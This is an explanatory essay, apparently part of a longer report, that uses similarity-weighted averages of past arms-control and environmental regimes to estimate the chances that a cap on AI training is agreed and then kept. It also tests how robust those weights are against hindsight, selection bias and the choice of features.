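Lovallo and colleagues also used similarity ratings, but they compared each new case with a whole reference class, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient cases. In their film study, raters compared each new film with 40 others using little more than a poster and a line or two of description, according to McKinsey's interview with Lovallo, *How to take the ‘outside view’*.

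This method assumes that people's general sense of similarity reflects whatever drives the outcome. That is plausible for films, which most people know well, but less so for treaties. A rater might well call nuclear weapons and AI similar because both are frightening, so it helps to score specific features.

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, worked out when a similarity-weighted average makes sense. They proved that anyone whose judgements meet a few conditions must be forecasting as if by this formula:

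forecast = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the forecast is the weighted share of successes. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary base rate. If only identical cases get weight, it is the success rate among exact matches, but there are no exact matches for a cap on AI training.

The most important condition concerns pooling evidence. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, illustrate it with a patient who consults two doctors. The doctors reason the same way but have treated different people, and each thinks an operation is more likely to succeed than fail. If the condition holds, they should still think so after combining their records.

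A weighted average of past outcomes can't fall outside their range, so it fails when a trend continues beyond the past cases. Suppose operations succeed 10% of the time for patients who score 1 on some test, 20% for those who score 2, 30% for 3 and 40% for 4. Most people would guess 50% for a patient who scores 5, but a weighted average can't go above 40%. A cap on AI training is close to the difficult end of the scale on nearly every feature. If difficulty keeps lowering the chance of success, a weighted average will be too optimistic because it includes easier cases.

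The method also assumes that one case does not cause another. Gilboa and his co-authors think the method suits predicting the outcome of a medical operation but not the chance of a war in the Middle East, since each war there changes the conditions for the next. Treaties are more like wars, since one can lead to another. New START replaced START, and negotiators drafted the biological weapons protocol to repair the 1972 convention. This is a good reason to treat the weighted forecast as an organised judgement rather than an objective probability.

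### From differences to weights

The weight of a past case depends on how far its scores are from those of the AI case:

weight = exp(−sum of b × difference²)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and each feature has its own *b*, which sets how much a difference on that feature lowers the weight. A case that matches on every feature gets a weight of 1. If *b* is 1, a case that differs by 0.5 on one feature and matches on the rest gets a weight of exp(−0.25) = 0.78.

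Gilboa and colleagues instead use the square root of the same sum as the exponent, which makes small differences reduce the weight more. A single difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.82 under their formula and 0.96 under the one above. Most of the regime scores could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, so it seems better for small differences to have little effect on the weight.

Uneven weights leave the forecaster with less information than the number of cases suggests. The effective sample size measures this:

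effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Four equally weighted cases give 4² ÷ 4 = 4. If one case has seven times the weight of each of the others, the result is 10² ÷ 52 = 1.9, so the four cases carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

The effective sample size doesn't measure how relevant the cases are. If every past regime were equally unlike AI, each might get a weight of 0.01, and the effective sample size would still equal the number of cases. A forecaster should therefore also look at the total weight.

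Power priors, which come from medical statistics, do take the total into account. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a spread of beliefs about the success rate, and updates it with data. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) builds the prior from an earlier study but multiplies that study's weight by a number *a*₀ between 0 and 1. If *p* is the success rate, the probability of seeing *s* successes and *f* failures is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ. Raising this to the power *a*₀ multiplies both *s* and *f* by *a*₀. An old trial in which 40 of 100 patients recovered, given a weight of 0.3, would count like a trial in which 12 of 30 did.

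Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, connect this discount to the standard way of combining studies that differ from one another, so there is some theory behind it. They discount a whole dataset by one number, whereas similarity weights discount each case separately, but the arithmetic is the same. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, the estimate is

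(1 + weighted successes) ÷ (2 + total weight)

Discounting the past cases pulls the forecast towards 50%, more strongly when they are a poor match. In a medical trial, results from new patients soon show whether the old data were misleading, but there are no new data on AI caps to correct a badly chosen discount.

### Will an agreement be reached?

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset includes failures as well as agreements. They split some of their 24 technologies into periods because some, such as rockets and satellites, became easier or harder over time to tell apart from civilian versions. This gives 29 cases in four groups. AI gets the code 1, 1 because military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI and because AI is widely integrated, and *b* is 1 for both features.

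| Group | Code | Cases | Agreements | Sum of squared differences | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to distinguish, integrated | 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 1, 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Easy to distinguish, integrated | 0, 1 | 16 | Left out at first | 1 | 0.37 |

The five exact matches are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. The sixteen cases in the last row are harder to score. For example, the victors in a war imposed limits on the losers' airships, railcars and torpedoes, and some other limits applied only in certain zones or at certain ports.

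Without those sixteen, states reached agreement in 6 of 13 cases, or 0.46. The weighted forecast takes three steps:

- Weighted agreements: (1 × 1) + (3 × 0.368) + (2 × 0.135) = 2.37
- Total weight: (5 × 1) + (6 × 0.368) + (2 × 0.135) = 7.48
- Forecast: 2.37 ÷ 7.48 = 0.32

The squared weights add up to 5.85, so the effective sample size is 7.48² ÷ 5.85 = 9.6. With a uniform prior, the estimate rises to (1 + 2.37) ÷ (2 + 7.48) = 0.36. Its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, so even if the method is sound, the true rate could easily be 20% or 50%.

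The coding of AI matters about as much as the weighting. AI models are spreading through the whole economy, but the largest training runs take place in a few buildings. Someone who thinks a cap concerns only those buildings could code AI as niche (1, 0). The six niche cases that are hard to distinguish would then have a weight of 1 and the other seven 0.37, giving 4.10 ÷ 8.58 = 0.48, which is higher than the unweighted rate.

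Now add the sixteen cases. Each of them differs from AI on one feature and gets a weight of only 0.37, but together they weigh 16 × 0.368 = 5.89, more than the five exact matches. If all sixteen count as agreements, the forecast is

(2.37 + 5.89) ÷ (7.48 + 5.89) = 0.62

Dropping the three limits imposed on defeated states lowers this to 0.58. The forecast has nearly doubled from 0.32 because of machine guns, artillery and other weapons that few people would compare with AI. Gilboa and colleagues designed the formula to work this way, since one of their conditions is that enough weak evidence must eventually outweigh any amount of strong evidence.

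One remedy is to count each group once, however many cases it contains. The four groups have success rates of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1, and weighting those rates by similarity gives 0.47. But this treats a rate based on two cases as equally reliable as one based on sixteen.

A different list could also lower the forecast. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix gives ten of the technologies they left out, from semiconductors to railroads, the same codes as AI, and states have never agreed to limit any of them. These ten shouldn't count as failed negotiations, because nobody wanted a treaty limiting them. But counting them as failures would cut the original forecast to 2.37 ÷ 17.48 = 0.14, so a forecaster who wanted a particular answer could get anything from 0.14 to 0.62 by choosing the list.

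None of these numbers is the chance of a cap by a particular date. Vaynman and Volpe count agreements that emerged at any point in periods lasting decades, and some of those agreements required far less than a binding cap would.

### Would it be kept?

Nine of the regimes scored for comparison with AI produced an agreement, and the major powers kept seven of those agreements for ten years. The unweighted rate is 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78.

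The table gives the squared difference between each regime and the cap on every feature. For private firms, the entry is the square of the average difference across three parts: ownership, number of firms and firms' interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, differs by 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 on these parts, an average of about 0.42, so its entry is 0.17.

| Case | Dual use | Verifiability | Private firms | Pace | Stakes | Sum |
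|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.21 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.59 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| Naval treaties | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Missile limits | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.17 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.23 |
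| Basel accord | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.38 |
| Civil aviation | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.87 |
| Encryption controls | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

With *b* at 1 for every feature, the weight is exp(−sum). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's sum is 1.21, so its weight is exp(−1.21) = 0.30. Setting *b* to 2 for verifiability counts that column twice, which raises the treaty's sum to 1.27 and lowers its weight to 0.28. Counting pace double raises the sum to 1.77 and lowers the weight to 0.17.

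There is an argument for each of these changes. Whether a party gains by cheating depends largely on how likely it is to be caught, which supports giving verifiability more weight. Pace is a rough proxy for uncertainty about the problem, and that uncertainty was the best predictor of compliance in the environmental data.

| Case | Kept? | Equal | Verifiability double | Pace double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
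| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Naval treaties | Yes | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Missile limits | Yes | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Basel accord | Yes | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Civil aviation | Yes | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
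| Encryption controls | No | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Weight of kept cases | | 1.516 | 1.263 | 1.036 |
| Total weight | | 2.577 | 2.259 | 2.055 |
| **Forecast** | | **0.59** | **0.56** | **0.50** |
| Effective sample size | | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

All three forecasts are illustrations. They are well below 0.78, mainly because encryption holds 28% of the total weight in the first version and 35% in the third. Without encryption, where governments openly dropped the limit, the equal-weight forecast would be 0.81. Two of the successes, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, are also doubtful, and if both count as broken, the forecast falls to 0.47.

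Doubling a feature's *b* value also raises the total of the five values from 5 to 6, which makes the whole comparison stricter and shifts weight towards encryption whichever feature the forecaster chose. If the forecaster then scales all five values down to total 5 again, the forecast is 0.60 with verifiability doubled and 0.55 with pace doubled. Extra emphasis on verifiability therefore barely changes the forecast, and extra emphasis on pace lowers it by about four points.

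Pace isn't a very good substitute for uncertainty either. Adding the regimes' own uncertainty scores as a sixth feature, with a *b* of 1, gives 0.56, because negotiators understood encryption much better than anyone understands the dangers of frontier AI.

The nine regimes have a total weight of 2.58, so together they count for less than three exact matches. With a uniform prior, the equal-weight forecast becomes (1 + 1.516) ÷ (2 + 2.577) = 0.55, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, more than twice the 9-point gap between 0.59 and 0.50.

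Multiplying the two estimates that include a prior (0.36 × 0.55) gives about a 20% chance that an agreement is both reached and kept. The two estimates come from different lists of cases, and the first covers agreements weaker than a cap, so the 20% is more an illustration of the method than a forecast.

### Choosing how strict to be

With plenty of data, a forecaster could estimate the *b* values from past cases. Gilboa and colleagues suggest hiding each outcome in turn, predicting it from the other cases, and choosing the values that give the smallest total squared error.

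Fitting weights to past cases works badly for treaties. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) contrasts car thefts, which are numerous and depend on a few features, with revolutions, which are rare and could depend on almost anything. When there are many features and few cases, several sets of weights will usually fit the past equally well, so reasonable people with the same data can reach different forecasts. Adding a feature can even worsen the fit, because it leaves each case with fewer close matches.

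Among the nine regimes, both broken ones score 1 on verifiability, and none of the kept ones scores above 0.5. A forecaster who gave verifiability a very large *b* and ignored everything else would therefore fit all nine outcomes perfectly. But the cap scores 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, so three kept regimes and two broken ones would be equally close to it, and the forecast would be 0.60. Rescoring the cap at 0.7 would move the forecast to nearly 1, and rescoring it at 0.8 would move it to nearly 0. The verifiability scores are also among the most likely to reflect hindsight, so the perfect fit should count for very little.

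With so few cases, it is safer to use the same *b* for every feature and to choose it before calculating any forecast. One way to choose *b* is to ask how many past regimes that differ from the cap by half the scale on all five features would together be worth one exact match. If the answer is about three or four, *b* should be 1, since each such regime then has a weight of exp(−5 × 0.25) = 0.29.

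| *b* | Half-matches worth one exact match | "Reached", 13 cases | "Kept", 9 cases | Effective sample size, "kept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 3.3 |

The forecast for "kept" varies much more across these rows than it did when one feature counted double. Values between 0.5 and 1 seem most defensible. At 2, encryption alone gets half the weight, and the modest correlations in the environmental data don't justify that much confidence in any set of features. A forecaster who would rather not choose can publish the whole range.

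Sometimes it is better to count every case equally. Researchers who combine forecasts from several sources have often found a simple average hard to beat, because it doesn't add errors from badly estimated weights. A forecaster should probably use equal weights if two people who score the regimes independently rank them in very different orders, or if the effective sample size is below about five. Someone who half trusts the scores can average the weighted and unweighted forecasts, which for "kept" gives (0.59 + 0.78) ÷ 2 = 0.68.

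Choosing the cases carefully matters even more with equal weights. For "reached", counting every case once gives 0.46 with thirteen cases and 22 ÷ 29 = 0.76 with all of them.

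## Testing whether the weights can be trusted

The weighted estimates are 36% for reaching a cap on AI training and 55% for keeping it. They would look just as precise if the scores behind them were wrong, but a forecaster can look for signs of most of the likely mistakes.

### Hindsight in the scores

When a feature separates failed regimes from successful ones too neatly, as verifiability does here, coders may have let a regime's failure influence how they scored it.

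To test for hindsight, a forecaster can recruit one group of coders who see only documents from before each agreement, such as negotiating records and intelligence estimates, and a second group who see the full history. If the second group rates the problems whose agreements failed as harder than the first group does, but the two groups agree about the successes, the gap is probably due to hindsight, and the forecaster should use the first group's scores. The first group should not see the treaty text either. Mitchell argues that problems shape the design of institutions, so a long inspection annex would show the coders how hard the negotiators had found the problem.

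This works less well for famous cases, because anyone who studies arms control will recognise the Biological Weapons Convention. The forecaster can at least ask coders afterwards which regimes they recognised, and check whether those scores differ from the rest.

Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, describes a similar separation. One set of people judged what made cooperation difficult, and a different set coded what each treaty said. At least two coders read every treaty after nine months of training, and they disagreed on about 4% of the questions about its text. Koremenos acknowledges that judging the underlying problem is much less straightforward, so a forecaster should expect more disagreement on those judgments.

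Explicit rules help. Under *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to the book from the same project, coders rate an enforcement problem as high if at least some states would gain by defecting while others cooperate. Arms control usually meets this test, but women's right to vote does not, since a country has no reason to abolish it just because a treaty partner has. Coders can apply the rule without knowing how a treaty turned out.

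The forecaster also needs to know whether two coders agree more often than they would by luck. Cohen's kappa measures this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 20 problems as hard or easy to verify.

| | Coder B: hard | Coder B: easy |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: hard | 8 | 3 |
| Coder A: easy | 2 | 7 |

Coders A and B agree on 15 of the 20 problems, or 75%. Coder A calls 55% of the problems hard and coder B calls 50% hard. If they had labeled the problems at random in those proportions, they would have agreed (0.55 × 0.5) + (0.45 × 0.5) = 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) classes that value as fair, values from 0.61 to 0.80 as moderate, and values above 0.81 as strong.

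Raw agreement can be misleading when coders use one label for nearly everything, as *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* also points out. If each coder called 18 of the 20 problems hard, but both called only the same 16 hard, they would agree 80% of the time. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa would be −0.11.

Kappa in this form treats 0.5 and 0.6 as a complete disagreement, so it doesn't suit scores on a scale. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, part of an online methods book, recommends Krippendorff's alpha, which handles scales, several coders and missing scores. It also warns that two coders' scores can be highly correlated even if the coders never agree. For similarity weights, a constant gap between coders matters only if different people score AI and the past regimes, because a coder who scores everything 0.2 too high, including AI, doesn't change the differences between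 AI and those regimes.

Experts can also lean in one direction on one feature but not on another. The two teams that built the environmental datasets scored malignancy similarly. But Breitmeier and colleagues report that when the teams disagreed about power, one team gave the states pushing for action the stronger position about 70% of the time.

If agreement on a feature is poor, the forecaster should rewrite the scoring rule and try again, or drop the feature. The International Regimes Database's *IRD Data Protocol* lets coders record how uncertain they are about their answers, so a forecaster can see which scores to vary first.

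Good agreement between coders doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because two coders who both know how the regimes turned out can make the same mistake. The effect on the forecast may be limited, though. If hindsight had made all seven successes score 0.2 too low on both verifiability and distributional stakes, correcting the scores would raise the forecast for "kept" from 0.59 to 0.65.

### Negotiations that produced no treaty

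A list of treaties includes only negotiations that succeeded. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee (2020) show how misleading that is. They counted American trade and investment negotiations since 1975 that reached at least one formal round of talks.

| American negotiations | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate in a list of treaties | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
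| Trade agreements | 16 | 18 | 100% | 47% |
| Investment treaties | 42 | 19 | 100% | 69% |

Adding a few well-known failures is not enough. A forecaster who found all 16 trade agreements but only six of the failures would calculate 16 ÷ 22 = 73%, still far above 47%. A list with hardly any failures, or only famous ones, is probably incomplete. To test a list, the forecaster can pick a few subjects and search diplomatic records and newspapers for every attempt.

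In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complain that research on regimes has no control group. They quote Underdal's worry that the field may be "biased in favor of positive findings". Some failures are easy to overlook because governments never began formal talks, as with coral reefs. In others, talks stalled or governments gave up.

States have no treaty on countless subjects, such as street litter, so nobody can count them all. Dimitrov and colleagues count the lack of a treaty as a failure only if an agreement was possible. The parties must have had something to gain from one, and at least one other condition must have favoured it, such as pressure from campaigners or from the most powerful state.

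That rule is sensible, but it leaves out deadlocks, and a cap on AI training may be one. A success rate based only on possible agreements estimates the chance of success if both governments would gain from a cap. The forecaster still has to multiply that rate by the chance that both would gain.

Vaynman and Volpe avoided part of the problem by starting from military technologies instead of treaties. They instructed coders to look for proposals that governments rejected before any international discussion. They then checked their categories against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This check could reveal agreements they had missed but not failed negotiations, so their list may still somewhat overstate how often governments reach agreement.

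Treaty lists bias the forecast for "kept" less, because it covers only agreements that took effect. *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016) argues that critics sometimes overstate selection bias when the sample matches the population of interest. But the list must include treaties that have since ended. The International Regimes Database contains only regimes that were still operating at the end of the twentieth century, which may partly explain why it records no declines in compliance.

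### Features chosen to suit a conclusion

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied how American leaders used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam. They concluded from the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler that they should not appease an aggressor. The Korean War made gradual escalation look sensible. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a warning from the same country, but they gave it less weight than the other analogies. Khong argues that people choose analogies by surface similarities, then hold on to them and ignore contrary evidence.

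Scoring features makes it harder to favour a preferred analogy, but a forecaster can still do so by choosing which features to score. If the list of features changed after the first forecast came out, that is a reason for suspicion. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the features, scoring rules and *b* values (how much each feature counts) before calculating anything, then publishing the forecast under every reasonable set of these choices.

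The table below leaves out one feature at a time and scales up the other four so that the *b* values still total 5.

| Feature left out | Forecast for "kept" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Dual use | 0.69 |
| Pace of change | 0.65 |
| Verifiability | 0.58 |
| Private firms | 0.54 |
| Distributional stakes | 0.51 |

Someone who wanted a treaty could drop dual use, arguing that it matters mainly because it makes inspection harder, which verifiability already covers, and report 0.69. An opponent could drop distributional stakes as too subjective to score and report 0.51. Both arguments are defensible, so readers need to see the whole table.

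The choice of cases can be biased in the same way. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the technologies they left out, such as semiconductors, would have made their theory look better. A forecaster should check how each exclusion changes the result and be most suspicious of exclusions that favor the forecaster's own theory.

### Cases that share the same powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the missile limits and the Chemical Weapons Convention all depended heavily on Washington and Moscow. Governments concluded the first agreement in each case between 1968 and 1993. A change in relations between the two could affect several of these agreements at once, so the four cases provide less information than four unrelated ones would.

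If *n* equally weighted cases have a correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the four are worth 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. Nobody can estimate the correlation reliably from four cases, so 0.5 is a guess. It can't be 1, because the Soviet Union broke the biological convention while it was observing the missile limits.

The same correction lowers the effective sample size of the weighted set of nine regimes from 6.5 to 4.9, around the level where equal weights become the safer choice.

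A forecaster can test whether a group of related cases is driving the forecast by removing the whole group. Removing the four superpower agreements lowers the forecast for "kept" from 0.59 to 0.56. A milder adjustment, multiplying each of their weights by 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4, gives 0.57. Dependence among the cases therefore hardly changes the estimate, but it makes it less certain.

### Predicting each regime from the others

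The most direct test of the weights is to hide one regime's outcome, predict it from the other eight, and repeat this for all nine. In each round, the weights depend on how much the other regimes resemble the hidden one rather than AI.

The Brier score measures how accurate the predictions are. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the powers kept the agreement and 0 if they didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

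| Hidden regime | Kept? | Weighted forecast | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Naval treaties | Yes | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Missile limits | Yes | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Basel accord | Yes | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Civil aviation | Yes | 0.86 | 0.75 |
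| Encryption controls | No | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.149** | **0.219** |

The similarity weights do better on every regime, although they still give both failed regimes more than a 70% chance of success. Encryption alone accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement.

The comparison is slightly unfair to equal weights because hiding a failure makes the remaining record look better, so equal weights produce their highest forecasts for the cases that failed. A constant forecast of 78% would score 0.173, which is still worse than 0.149 even though the 78% comes from knowing all nine outcomes.

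The weights score better with the two regimes that actually failed than they would with any of the other 35 possible pairs from the nine. If the features had nothing to do with the outcomes, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of this happening. This is the strongest result that nine regimes with two failures could give, but it still doesn't prove much, because a forecaster who tried ten unrelated sets of weights would have about a 25% chance of getting such a result at least once by luck.

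Hindsight could also explain the advantage over equal weights, because whoever scored these regimes knew how they had ended. Verifiability is the feature most open to suspicion of hindsight bias. Without it, the Brier score rises to 0.180 and nearly half of the advantage disappears.

The result also depends on two doubtful codings. If the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol both count as broken, the similarity weights score 0.277 and equal weights score 0.313. The similarity weights still do better, but both methods do worse than predicting 50% every time.

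Nine cases are more useful for exposing bad weights. For example, weighting the regimes by distributional stakes alone, with a *b* of 5, gives a Brier score of 0.236, which is worse than the score from equal weights. The difference might be due to chance, but equal weights are simpler and harder to manipulate. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use more complicated weights for AI if they can't beat equal weights even on the cases their author knew while designing them.

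### When no past case is close

A weighted average always produces a result, even if every past case is a poor match. Two checks help show whether AI lies outside the range of past experience.

One test is to compare the cap's scores with the highest and lowest among the past regimes. The cap scores 0.95 on pace, just above encryption's 0.9. It scores 0.9 on distributional stakes, where the highest of the nine regimes is the naval treaties at 0.7. (The Baruch Plan scored 1, but it never took effect.) The cap also scores 0.9 on uncertainty about the problem, well above the Montreal Protocol's 0.6. It is therefore at or beyond the difficult end of the past regimes' range on three measures.

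The other check compares average weights. When a past regime is hidden, the other eight have an average weight of 0.47. For the cap, the nine regimes average 0.29. Encryption is the only past regime with a lower average, at 0.22, and the next lowest past regime is the Biological Weapons Convention, at 0.39. The method also predicted those two regimes worst. This may be a coincidence, since any method based on a mostly successful record will miss the failures, but it is still worrying.

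The cap has one fairly close match, encryption. But if uncertainty counts as a sixth feature, the cap is slightly further from its closest match than any of the nine regimes is from its own.

There is no standard rule for how much to widen a forecast here, but halving every weight is a reasonable start. With a uniform prior, that lowers the estimate for "kept" only from 55% to 53%, but raises its standard deviation from 21 to 24 percentage points. The range within one standard deviation is then about 29% to 78%. Ignoring the past would give an estimate of 50% with a standard deviation of 29 points, so the nine regimes do not narrow the forecast very much. Since the cap lies at the difficult end, the lower half of the 29% to 78% range should also get more weight than the upper half.

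Five technologies match AI exactly in the "reached" forecast, but this is weak evidence that the forecast avoids the problem. They match on only two features, and exact matches are easy to find with so few.

### The view that AI has no precedent

The scoring already includes the real differences that lead some people to think AI is too unlike anything before it for weighting to help. Hatz collects the usual ones from critics of the nuclear analogy, and they include AI's many uses, the large part that private companies play and the disagreement among experts about the risks.

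A better objection is that the features leave out AI's potential to help a government deceive inspectors or plan how to exploit a violation. No technology limited by a past treaty could do this. If AI changes how governments make decisions, records of how they behaved without it may be poor evidence. This is more worrying for "kept" than for "reached", because a cap has to survive ten years of such changes, but negotiators might sign one before most of them happen.

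The usual reply is that people who reject explicit comparisons still make hidden ones. Someone who says that AI has no precedent and then puts the chance of a lasting cap at 5% probably got that number from a few remembered cases in which great powers refused to give up a weapon. Those cases are still a reference class, but nobody else can see which cases it includes or how much each one counts.

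Hatz also notes that policymakers already use the nuclear analogy, and that writers mean different things by it. Some mean the 1940s plans for international control, while others mean the International Atomic Energy Agency or later arms control treaties. The Baruch Plan failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted, so "AI is like nuclear weapons" could support almost any forecast until the speaker says which case they mean.

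The reply is a convincing criticism of unaided judgement, which did little better than guessing in Green and Armstrong's experiments, but it doesn't show that the weighted forecast is accurate. Still, someone who believed that we can learn nothing about AI from the past would have little reason to move either estimate away from 50%. The chance that a cap is both reached and kept would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, higher than the 20% that came from weighting past cases.
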